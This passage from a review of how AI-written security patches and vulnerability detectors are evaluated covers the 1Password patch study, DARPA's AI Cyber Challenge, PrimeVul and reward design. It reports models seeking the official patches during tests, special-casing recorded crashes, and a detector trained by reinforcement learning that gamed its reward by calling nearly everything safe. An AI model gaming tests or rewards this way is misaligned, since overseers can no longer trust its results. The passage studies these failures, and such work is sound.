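These gaps are also a problem for checks that use the official fix as the standard. A comparison like Meta's gives no credit to a patch for closing a gap, and may reject it for behaving differently from the developers' version.

Garware found a recent example in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. PraisonAI should run tool code from a local folder only if the operator has allowed it. The developers added this condition in two places but missed a third function that loads the same kind of file. In version 4.6.31 the original attack failed, but the third function still ran a harmless test file. The next version, 4.6.32, closed this gap, which the official advisory describes as a bypass of the earlier patch. Garware called the loading functions directly rather than attacking a running server. This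 was the only such gap among six hand-picked cases, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

Even the version number in an advisory can be wrong. The PraisonAI records list 4.5.139 as the release with the first fix, but the condition first appears in the code of 4.5.140.

### Repairing the cause or guarding the crash

Attacks find the gaps in a patch one at a time, while Kumushi is meant to avoid leaving gaps by directing the model to the place where the program first goes wrong. It fuzzes the program for 12 hours, starting from the original crashing input, to find other inputs that crash it. It then records which functions run before each crash and adds others that handle related data. It ranks functions highest when several independent kinds of evidence point to them, and gives the model the top 20. The prompt also tells the model to reject bad data where it enters,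 and to add a guard at the crash site only as a last resort.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the audio library libsndfile. In one compressed format, each block starts with 4 bytes per channel, and the decoder then reads 4 bytes per channel at a time. In a stereo file, the number of bytes after the first 8 must be a multiple of 8. A 1,024-byte block leaves 1,016 bytes, which is 127 × 8. If a malformed file specifies a block size of 1,020, the remaining 1,012 bytes aren't a multiple of 8, and the decoder can write past the end of its buffer.

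Codex added checks inside the decoding loop that skip any write beyond the buffer. Kumushi made the program reject the file as soon as it reads the impossible block size. Codex had worked out the same rule in its reasoning but dropped it after reading more of the surrounding code.

The researchers compared the two agents on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities, using GPT-5.2 for both. Three graduate students in software security rated each patch that passed all the automatic checks, without knowing which agent had written it. By majority vote, they classified a patch as a root-cause fix if it repaired the broken invariant at its source, or as a symptom fix if it only prevented the crash.

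| Result | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Pass crash replay and existing tests | 175 | 174 |
| Also stop every crash found in 12 hours of fuzzing | 152 | 153 |
| Root-cause fixes | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Symptom fixes | 23 (15.1%) | 34 (22.2%) |
| Symptom fixes that guard the crash site | 7 | 13 |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $4.02 | $0.86 |

The automatic checks showed no clear difference between the two agents, and the difference in root-cause fixes could also be chance. The students favoured Kumushi more clearly when they compared patches directly. Of the 144 vulnerabilities where both agents had a patch to judge, they preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 and Codex's for 39, and rated the two equal for 37.

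It is uncertain how much of this is due to the ranking of functions, because Kumushi was prompted to write the kind of patch that the students were told to prefer, and Codex was not. Adding a few sentences to Codex's prompt might have closed part of the gap.

Only 3 of the 305 patches, all from Codex, special-cased the recorded crash by blocking just the kind of input that had caused it. Many more patches put guards in the wrong place.

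A patch that the students labeled a symptom fix is not necessarily exploitable, because they judged what it repaired and did not have to break it. A patch in the right place can also fail, as the 2016 fix to plexus-utils did. It checked the path immediately before writing the file but compared it incorrectly.

Kumushi's approach also fails when the evidence from the crash doesn't lead back to the cause. In one mruby bug, the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the destination of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of the new instruction, and the program crashed much later. Kumushi added a guard near the crash. Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, found that the jump was off by one byte, and corrected the compiler.

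## Expert review and competition scoring

People who know a program can reject a patch for reasons that no test covers, such as a lost feature or a guard in the wrong function. Manual review is slow, so researchers usually review a sample by hand and check the rest automatically. Two well-known sets of results depend heavily on how this work was split between people and machines. One comes from the password manager company 1Password, and the other from a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

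### Six hard vulnerabilities

Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research unit, published a study in August 2026 and revised it in October. 1Password's summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), describes tests on six vulnerabilities disclosed so recently that the models had probably not seen the official fixes in training. Each fix required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a Java framework for building applications on language models.

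The researchers gave each vulnerability to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three environments, with nine prompts and 20 attempts at each combination. This produced 540 patches from each model for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, as a real bug report might. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official patch. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown of the other 6,080.

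| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the vulnerability and changes nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closes the vulnerability but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the vulnerability open | 49.3% |
| Closes the vulnerability but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Leaves the vulnerability open and adds a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. Some of the patches in the second row rejected valid input, and others replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

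The last three rows add up to the study's headline figure, 53.9% after rounding. This is a share of all attempts, including any that a simple check would have caught, so it does not measure how often accepted patches are wrong. In Yu and colleagues' study, 27% of all attempts passed every test, about the same as 1Password's 26% rate of clean fixes. The studies used different vulnerabilities and models, so the match may be a coincidence.

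### Escaping characters in Spring AI

1Password describes more than a third of the patches that closed a vulnerability as fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Its example is the Spring AI flaw, in which a user's text could reach an evaluator for Spring's expression language. Expressions in this language can call Java code, so an attacker whose text is evaluated may be able to run programs on the server.

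In a simplified example, an application searches documents with the expression `author == 'X'`, where X is whatever the user typed. If the user types a quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the evaluator treats the text after it as part of the expression. Both models often dealt with the real flaw by escaping selected characters, marking them so that the evaluator reads them as ordinary text. This stops the recorded attack, but it fails if the patch misses a character that has the same effect, or if another function passes text to the evaluator without escaping it. The correct fix is a restricted evaluator that cannot run arbitrary code, so that an attacker who gets past the quotation marks gains much less.

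The 26% of patches that the researchers counted as fixes includes fragile ones. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts robust fixes at 17% of all patches, which would mean that about a third of the 26% were fragile.

### Why reports give both 65% and 31%

Early press reports said the models succeeded 65% of the time when the prompt contained correct guidance, but the updated summary gives 31%. The two figures seem to measure different things. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports "fix-success" rates from the original paper for three kinds of guidance. A Japanese article on the revised paper, Yamashita's *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (2026), gives the shares of clean fixes for two of those kinds.

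| Guidance in the prompt | "Fix success", original paper | Clean fixes, revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

In every row, the figure on the right is 48% or 49% of the one on the left. The simplest explanation is that "fix success" includes patches that closed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour, and that the revision counts only clean fixes. In the updated summary, wrong guidance reduces success to 15%, which matches the left-hand column. The summary therefore seems to compare a clean-fix rate of 31% with a looser rate of 15%. On either measure, correct guidance gave about four times as many successes as wrong guidance.

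Across all 6,080 patches, clean fixes made up 56% of those that closed the vulnerability without adding another. No mixture of these three groups gives a share that high, so either some prompts belong to none of the groups or the counting method differed between the two editions.

Underhill reports that the models often followed a wrong instruction even when the results of their own tool calls contradicted it, which is probably the study's most useful finding. More detailed prompts raised fix success from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities.

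### Models graded most of the patches

Claude and GPT graded their own patches and each other's, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites the original paper section by section. The researchers reviewed only some of the 6,080 patches, and their review agreed with the models' grades 65.9% of the time. The headline percentages therefore measure the two models' opinions, which experts checked for reliability.

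The graders treated each project's official fix as correct, but the kernel developers' first fix for the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, contained an off-by-one error. The developers corrected it in their next change, but the graders had only the first version, so a patch with the same error matched the official fix. The researchers later compared the patches with the corrected code and found the error in 248 of 783. The graders had noticed it in 24 of those. If the other 224 count as new vulnerabilities, the overall share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%.

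The graders made another documented error on the Chrome flaw, a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved the flaw to another function, and the graders marked many of these as clean. Both errors make the models look better than they were. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements also favor the models, so the true share of clean fixes could be above or below 26%.

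flyingpenguin also objects that the study has no human baseline. The paper discusses human fixes for two programs, Linux and the web server freenginx, and both first fixes were faulty. Two cases can't give a rate, but they are a reminder that these vulnerabilities are hard for people too.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out that the FLAWED paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry, and that the paper claimed there was very little earlier work but did not cite Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain also found arithmetic errors in the paper.

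Six vulnerabilities are too few to estimate a general success rate, because success varied widely from one to another. If clean-fix rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across vulnerabilities, an average over six would have a standard error of at least 10 points, however many patches the models wrote for each. The researchers also chose vulnerabilities that need complicated fixes, and the title of the revised paper now reflects this.

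1Password now acknowledges that its use of default tool settings, cost limits and some deliberately misleading prompts may also have limited what the tools could produce. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a newsletter from SANS (2026), a security training organisation, one practitioner describes excellent results when a skilled reviewer repeatedly asks the model to improve its patch, but gives no figures.

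Anthropic, whose model was one of the two tested, told 1Password that patch generation has outpaced verification. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. The model graders' poor record supports the advice against relying on inspection. But running patches can also miss flaws. The escaping patches would pass a replay of the known attack on Spring AI, and a test of the Linux patches would have to hit the exact boundary where the off-by-one error matters.

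### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Systems from seven of the original 42 teams competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. They worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching versions of 24 open-source C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and writing patches. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had prepared 63 vulnerabilities, most of them written by hand and based on old flaws, so that the models could not reproduce memorised fixes.

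In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the official results and the teams' code. They include members of the winning team and of the company that organised the competition, so they had unusually good access but were not neutral observers.

A patch earned 3 to 6 points and a proof of concept 1 to 2, with more points for faster work. In the semifinal, a team needed its own proof of concept for a vulnerability before it could score with a patch. The final removed this rule and tested each patch against every team's proofs of concept. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could therefore fail on a rival's. This held-out check was weaker when few teams had found the vulnerability, because there were few other inputs to test the patch with.

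The table shows the results and the main ways each system screened its patches before submitting them. The counts of correct patches are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Patches judged | Correct | Share correct | Proofs of concept replayed before submission | Extra screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | All available | Model as judge |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None |
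| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | All available | None |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | Up to 5 | Model as judge and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a proof of concept |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Model as judge and 5 minutes of fuzzing |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | All available | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | One | None |

All seven systems also checked that the patched program compiled, and all except BugBuster ran the project's own tests. Even so, only 99 of the 202 patches were correct. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted 89 of the 103 wrong ones.

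Zhang, Park and colleagues trace these two teams' low accuracy to bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects. They think the bursts probably resulted from the teams' strategies, such as having several processes write patches in parallel without adequate checks for duplicates. FuzzingBrain, for example, ran 23 separate strategies. If several of them make the same wrong diagnosis, that one error can be counted as several wrong patches.

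The three systems with low accuracy, RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, may also have done worse because they were the only ones that tried to patch suspected vulnerabilities without a proof of concept. These patches can't be tested by replaying a crash, so the check on them is even weaker than usual. All three systems held them back for a while, and RoboDuck submitted them only if its ordinary patches had been succeeding. The results don't show how many of the wrong patches were made without a proof of concept.

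### What the accuracy penalty encouraged

The organisers reduced a team's score on each project according to its accuracy, *r*, the share of its submissions for that project that were correct. Zhang, Park and colleagues report a negligible reduction at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, which gives reductions of 0.01%, 6.25% and 12.96%.

A rule like this does little to discourage guessing. Suppose a team has 8 points on a project, 2 for a proof of concept and 6 for a patch, and is unsure about its patch for another suspected vulnerability. If that patch is correct, it earns 6 more points. If we ignore time and the competition's other bonuses, the fourth-power formula gives these scores.

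| Wrong submissions so far | Score now | If the new patch is wrong | If it is correct | Chance of success at which submitting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.90 | 14.00 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 7.90 | 7.50 | 13.95 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 7.50 | 6.96 | 13.64 | 8.0% |
| 3 | 6.96 | 6.42 | 13.13 | 8.1% |

A team in this position should submit any patch with a one-in-ten chance of being right. The scoring rule in effect treats the harm from a wrong patch as 2% to 9% of the benefit from a correct one. That may suit a competition meant to encourage new techniques, but a developer who installs a wrong patch could lose far more.

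The penalty also applied to each project separately, which limited how many points a burst of wrong submissions could remove. Forty wrong submissions alongside two correct ones would remove about 82% of a team's points on that project but none of its points elsewhere. This helps explain why RoboDuck lost only 7.2% of its total score when more than two thirds of its patches were wrong. Its patches earned 101.6 points before the penalty, slightly more than Buttercup's 100.9. Even so, the penalty was enough to drop RoboDuck out of second place, 8.7 points behind Buttercup.

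Bundles gave teams a stronger reason to be careful. A bundle linked findings about the same vulnerability, usually a proof of concept and a patch. A fully correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and a wrong one could lose the team as many. Of the 99 bundles submitted, 8 were wrong, 7 of them because the patch did not work. But a team could submit a doubtful patch without bundling it and risk only the milder penalty.

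### How well screening worked

Atlantis, the winning system, used *PatchIsland* to coordinate six patching agents of its own and two existing ones, Aider and SWE-agent. When one agent's patch passed the checks, the others stopped, which carries the same risk as retrying. Atlantis reduced this risk by using one proof of concept while it wrote a patch and replaying all the available ones before submission.

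It also tested existing patches on each new crash and wrote another patch only if none of them stopped the crash. This was mainly to avoid duplicates, but it can also expose a patch that guards only the first crash site.

Artiphishell kept several candidate patches, waited at least an hour for more crashes to arrive, and preferred the patches that stopped the most crashes. It also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. All 11 of its submitted patches were correct, but a system that is right only 76% of the time would get 11 out of 11 about once in 20 tries. Zhang, Park and colleagues think its strict screening and the particular vulnerabilities it patched both helped.

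They also observe that the more accurate systems replayed several proofs of concept, fuzzed their patches or used a model to review them. RoboDuck replayed every proof of concept it had and still did badly, so none of these measures guarantees accuracy. Technical failures make the comparison even harder. BugBuster's four patches, for instance, reflect a submission bug that lost it most of its patch points.

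### Patches that only the experts rejected

The clearest evidence on expert review comes from a separate experiment by Zhang, Park and colleagues on the same 63 vulnerabilities. They ran Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent that searches code and writes patches, with models from about the time of the competition. They gave both agents a working proof of concept and the crash report. Two experts judged whether the patches that passed the usual automatic checks were correct.

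| Agent | Accepted patches | Judged correct | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (45.6%) |

Some of the wrong patches protected the program but made its output wrong. A patch to the image library libavif prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, where each colour depends on neighbouring pixels. A patch to the archive library Commons Compress needed only to refuse links that pointed outside the destination folder, but it also rewrote relative links as absolute ones. Other patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause, or prevented the use of freed memory by never freeing it.

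Reviewing each agent's patches took one person-week, or about 40 to 45 minutes per patch assuming a 40-hour week. The language models cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. At the same pace, one person would need about two years to read 1Password's 6,080 patches, which helps explain why that study relied on model graders.

### Comparing the two as evidence

Both projects tried to keep models from recalling published fixes. 1Password used new, complicated vulnerabilities, and DARPA's organisers mostly planted their own. Many of the planted flaws were textbook cases, and a few were artificial backdoors that could be correctly patched by deleting the code. Each simple agent could solve about half of the 63. The competition therefore probably makes patching look easier than it is, while 1Password's choice of complicated vulnerabilities makes it look harder.

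Incentives also affected the results. Off-by-1 Labs introduced itself with this study, and a high failure rate attracts attention, but the lab published all its patches and grading software so others can check the result. In the competition, a team could gain by submitting patches it expected to be wrong, so the overall 51% error rate partly reflects the scoring rules.

The two agents in the separate experiment had no such incentive, and experts reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. The agents' error rates of 38% and 46% are therefore the best estimate here of how often an accepted patch is wrong. These rates are close to the 42% of patches that failed developers' later tests in Yu and colleagues' study, although that study used tests rather than expert review. Atlantis and Buttercup had lower error rates, 16% and 21%, but those systems chose which patches to submit, and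 their rates come from the competition's scoring.

All of these competition figures describe models from 2025. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes a test of newer agents on 63 crashes from 24 projects, apparently the same set. Zhang, Park and colleagues call the agents' performance "striking". Each agent had up to three attempts per crash and received the error output whenever a check failed.

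## Perturbation and transfer tests of vulnerability detectors

Developers can run and attack a patched program, but a vulnerability detector gives only an answer, usually "vulnerable" or "safe". That answer can match the label for reasons unrelated to security. To check for this, researchers edit the code so that they know the right answer (a perturbation test), or try the detector on code from another source (a transfer test). Many detectors with good benchmark scores have done badly on both.

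### How fixes become labels

Training a detector takes thousands of labelled functions, more than experts can easily review by hand, so most large datasets take their labels from projects' version histories. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The dataset's builders collect commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed known vulnerabilities. They label the old version of each changed function vulnerable, and label the new version and any functions the commit didn't change safe. The detector trains on most of the functions and is scored on how well it matches the labels on the rest.

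Commits often do more than fix one flaw. Suppose a commit adds a missing length check to `copy_name`, renames that function, and updates two others that call it. Only `copy_name` had a flaw, but the procedure labels the old versions of all three functions vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues had three reviewers read 50 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, a widely used dataset, and found that 76% of the labels were wrong. For BigVul, another popular dataset, they cite an earlier review that found 75% were wrong. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues surveyed 87 influential papers in *Direction for Detection*. They cite two reviews that found fewer wrong labels, 20% and 50% for Devign and 45% and 61% for BigVul. The reviewers read different samples, and their standards probably differed too. Ding and colleagues, for example, counted a label as wrong if the flaw was spread over several functions.

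Even a correct label can be impossible to work out from the function alone. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, give an example from a Linux driver that gets a string from `devm_kasprintf` and uses it without checking the result. This is a vulnerability only because a function that `devm_kasprintf` calls can run out of memory and return a null pointer. Models that saw only the driver's function consistently classified such code as safe, but a model could identify the missing check once the prompt included the other functions. A detector that has to learn the label "vulnerable" without that context can rely on little except how the function looks.

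### Shortcuts in the data

If researchers split a dataset at random, copies of the same function can end up in both the training and the test data, and a detector can then classify the test copies correctly by memorizing the training ones. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appeared in its training data, ignoring differences in spacing. For another dataset, CVEfixes, the figure was 18.9%.

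Some copies have contradictory labels. When developers fix a function twice, the middle version is labeled "safe" as the result of the first fix and "vulnerable" as the starting point of the second.

A random split also lets a detector train on code written after the code it is tested on. For example, the training data may contain the fixed version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test data. Developers sometimes fix the same mistake in several functions with one commit, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training data and others in the test data.

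Detectors may also use project style as a shortcut. Ristea and colleagues report that Devign's functions come from only two projects. If one project has a larger share of functions labelled vulnerable, a detector can raise its score by recognising that project's naming habits.

These problems make progress hard to measure. Ristea and colleagues plotted the scores that papers had reported on the three most popular datasets and found no clear upward trend on any of them.

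### What cleaning the data did to the scores

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove several of these shortcuts. They merged four existing datasets and deleted duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function the fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. Reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second. They trained detectors on the oldest 80% of the functions and tested them on the newest 10%, keeping functions from the same commit in the same split.

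The usual score for a detector is F1. It combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions the detector finds), and it is high only if both are high. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of vulnerable functions missed when the detector is allowed false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions.

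| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Vulnerable functions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% | 89.6% |

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly while its F1 score collapsed. About 97.3% of PrimeVul's test functions are safe, so a detector that labeled every function safe would be more accurate than StarCoder2.

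The well-known drop from 68% to 3% overstates the effect of clean data, because the model that scored 3% had trained on BigVul's noisy labels. After training on PrimeVul, the same model scored 18%. It could find about 72 of the 695 vulnerable test functions while raising up to 126 false alarms.

Some of the remaining drop occurs because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers precision. They make up 5.7% of BigVul but only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test data. If a detector had 68% precision and 68% recall on BigVul, the same recall and false alarm rate would give it 49% precision on PrimeVul, for an F1 of 57%. The further fall to 18% must have other causes. Ding and colleagues changed the labels, duplicates and split at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

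### Vulnerable functions paired with their fixes

PrimeVul also has a harder test of 564 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which share at least 80% of their text. A detector scores on a pair only if it classifies both functions correctly. Project style, variable names and length hardly differ within a pair, so they do little to help a detector tell the two functions apart.

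StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right and labeled both functions safe in 88%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% right and labeled both functions vulnerable in 54%.

GPT-4 probably detected some real differences between the paired functions, but not many. It got about 73 pairs right and 47 exactly backwards, and the two counts would be about equal if it could not distinguish the functions. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not outperform random guessing, which would get about 25% of pairs right. That is a little harsh, because a detector that usually gives both functions the same answer can't reach 25%, even if it is right whenever its answers differ.

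A detector can fail this test completely and still have an F1 of 67%. Half the functions are vulnerable, so a detector that calls everything vulnerable has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives that F1. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found two set-ups with exactly this F1 that got 0% and 1% of the pairs right.

Kaniewski and colleagues studied retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of known vulnerabilities for relevant examples and adds them to the model's prompt. They found 31 studies of such systems, but only six had published enough for others to run the system. They closely reproduced some of the published results, but others differed widely, partly because the original models were not openly available.

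They then ran five of the systems on PrimeVul's pairs, using open models with about 3 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the five models that worked with every system, Vul-RAG did best, with 20% of pairs right, and GRACE did worst, with 3%. Poor retrieval was only part of the problem, because the share of correct pairs rose to only 51% when the researchers supplied knowledge they already knew to be relevant.

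Stronger systems do better. VulTriage, one of the five systems, had achieved a reported 34% with GPT-4o, compared with 21% for the best open model here. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) got 40% of PrimeVul pairs right with three agents that reason in different ways and debate their disagreements. The debate settled 72% of the disputed cases correctly, while a majority vote would have settled only about 9%. On JITVUL, a second dataset, the system got 28.7% of pairs right. These are large gains since 2024, but the system still failed on most pairs in both datasets.

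### Removing the flaw from the code

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested five detectors by editing vulnerable programs. Some of their edits keep the flaw, so the detector should still report it. Others remove the flaw, so the detector should stop reporting it. This simplified example comes from SARD, the collection of test programs they used:

```c
int *data = (int *)alloca(10);             // makes room for 10 bytes
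int source[10] = {0};
memcpy(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));    // writes 40 bytes
```

The programmer wanted room for ten integers but asked for ten bytes. An integer usually takes four bytes, so the copy writes 30 bytes too many.

| Edit | Is the flaw still there? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make room for 9 bytes | Yes | Vulnerable |
| Copy 41 bytes | Yes | Vulnerable |
| Make room for 40 bytes | No | Safe |
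| Copy 10 bytes | No | Safe |
| Add `if (0==1) return;` at the start | Yes | Vulnerable |

Das and colleagues tested whether detectors react to irrelevant features by making edits that don't change what a program does. They renamed variables, changed the indentation, added a command that prints nothing, and added code that would run only if zero equaled one.

On average, the detectors changed their answer after only about 2% of the edits that slightly altered a flaw without removing it. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they also kept calling the code vulnerable after about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw. The table gives the 84% by detector, as a simple average over the study's ten types of flaw, and the largest fall in recall after an irrelevant edit.

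| Detector | Still "vulnerable" after the flaw is gone | Largest fall in recall after an irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 100% | 0.4% |
| ReVeal | 90% | 21% |
| DeepDFA | 89% | Almost none |
| DeepWukong | 72% | 29% |
| SySeVR | 70% | 10% |

DeepDFA shows why tests need both edits that are irrelevant to the flaw and edits that remove it. It tracks how data moves through a program and ignores conditions that never come true, so the irrelevant edits barely affected it. However, it usually failed to detect that the flaw had been removed. LineVul's recall also hardly changed, but renaming variables cut its precision by 68%.

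The 29% fall probably comes from how the dataset was built. Its creators "fixed" some vulnerable programs by putting the dangerous code behind a condition that is never true, such as `if(5!=5)`. Das and colleagues found 326 such files. DeepWukong and ReVeal had apparently learned to treat these conditions as a sign of safe code, so adding a harmless one to a vulnerable program could hide the flaw from them.

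The 84% is an average of very different results. SySeVR's prediction changed after 92% of the edits that removed a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same memory twice. But it also changed after 36% of the edits that kept the double free, so instability explains part of the 92%. All five detectors are specialised models trained on simplified programs, so the 84% does not apply directly to today's large language models.

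### Simple counts that match language models

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, asked how much a detector could achieve without reading the code. For each function in PrimeVul, they calculated 23 simple measures, such as the number of loops, `goto` statements and local variables, and trained a classifier on those numbers alone. Training took ten minutes.

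| Detector | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7% |
| Classifier using 23 simple measures | 7 million | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.6% |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | Not published | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | – | 4.4% |

The difference between UniXcoder and the simple classifier is well within the margin of error. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the F1 obtained with all 23 measures.

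A reviewer with limited time could reasonably use a count like this to decide where to start, because long, complicated functions have more places for a mistake and any commit is more likely to touch them. But the reviewer can't tell from the count where the flaw is or whether someone has fixed it. Fixes often add a check, which makes the function slightly longer, so a classifier based on the count would rate the fixed version as more dangerous.

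Weissberg and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that the language models also rely on length and complexity, because equal scores don't prove it. Adding the 23 measures to the language models changed their F1 by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models already had the same information. The researchers also compared each function with earlier and later versions from its project's history. Changes in the measures explained 42% of the variation in prediction changes for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul.

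Weissberg and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect, but the test can't fully separate length from meaning, because a real edit that adds 30 lines also changes what the function does. For the two largest models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the measures explained almost none of the variation. The researchers suspect that these two rely on other simple features, because a deeper analysis of the code should have given the models better scores.

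### Reinforcement learning on labels

The detectors discussed so far learned by imitating labelled examples or received only a prompt. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning and compared different rewards. They used pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions with some of their surrounding code.

Training with the simplest reward, +1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one, left the model worse at detection than it was before reinforcement learning. This is probably because a right label often comes with a wrong explanation, and the reward strengthens both. In a sample of 400 analyses by the original model, 138 had the right label, but the published percentages imply that only about 15 of those also identified the actual cause.

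Another reward required the model to name the right type of weakness, such as a buffer overflow. This sounds stricter, but the model learned to call nearly every function safe. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model raises an alarm on a share *h* of vulnerable functions and a share *f* of fixed ones, and a share *t* of its alarms on vulnerable functions name the right type. With equal numbers of each kind of function, and every alarm on a fixed function counted as wrong, the average reward is

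½(2*ht* − 1) + ½(1 − 2*f*) = *ht* − *f*.

A model that calls every function safe gets a reward of zero. In the same sample, 16 of the 138 alarms named the right type, so *t* was about 0.12. At that rate, raising alarms increases the reward only if the model raises them more than eight times as often on vulnerable functions as on fixed ones. A model that can barely tell the two apart gets a higher reward by never raising an alarm. With the simpler reward, *t* is in effect 1, so the model gains by raising alarms on any feature that is slightly more common in vulnerable functions, whether or not the feature is related to the flaw.

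The rewards that worked best were based on the model's explanation. A larger language model compared this explanation with the official description of the vulnerability and the developers' fix. The best version scored the type of weakness, its location and the reasoning separately. The table also includes MARCO, an earlier method that rewards mainly the label. A pair of vulnerable and fixed functions counts as right only if the model identifies the actual flaw in the vulnerable function and does not report it in the fixed one.

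| Version of Qwen3-4B | Pairs right | Flaw reported in neither function |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| After learning from examples | 15.0% | 79.7% |
| MARCO | 11.5% | 85.5% |
| Reward for a correct explanation | 21.1% | 68.9% |

Li and colleagues scored the final model again with a judge from a different developer, in case the model had learned to exploit biases in the original judge. The result was nearly the same, at 20.9%. However, the scoring gives the model credit for reporting a different flaw in the fixed function, because nobody knows whether one exists. The 21% could therefore be too high.

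Problems can also arise before reinforcement learning starts. Li and colleagues first trained the model on explanations written by a larger model. When the larger model was given the answer before writing its explanation, the smaller model learned to name specific published vulnerabilities with no basis in the code. Keeping only explanations in which the larger model had reached the right answer without help tripled the share of correct pairs.

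Other recent systems also reward more than a correct label. Li and colleagues' VULPO adjusts the rewards to offset "safe" being the easier answer, and gets 22.6% of pairs right. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a reward for the verdict, the type of weakness and the lines of code cited as evidence. The evidence is harder to guess than a yes-or-no label, but the reference answers come from another model, so that model's mistakes can become part of the reward. *Antares* (2026) trains a model to search a whole project for the vulnerable code. The model can read files but can't change them, so it can't check a suspected vulnerability by building and running a modified program.

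The choice of reward matters beyond detection, since some developers use a detector's verdict to reward models that write code.

### The same problem in malware and intrusion detection

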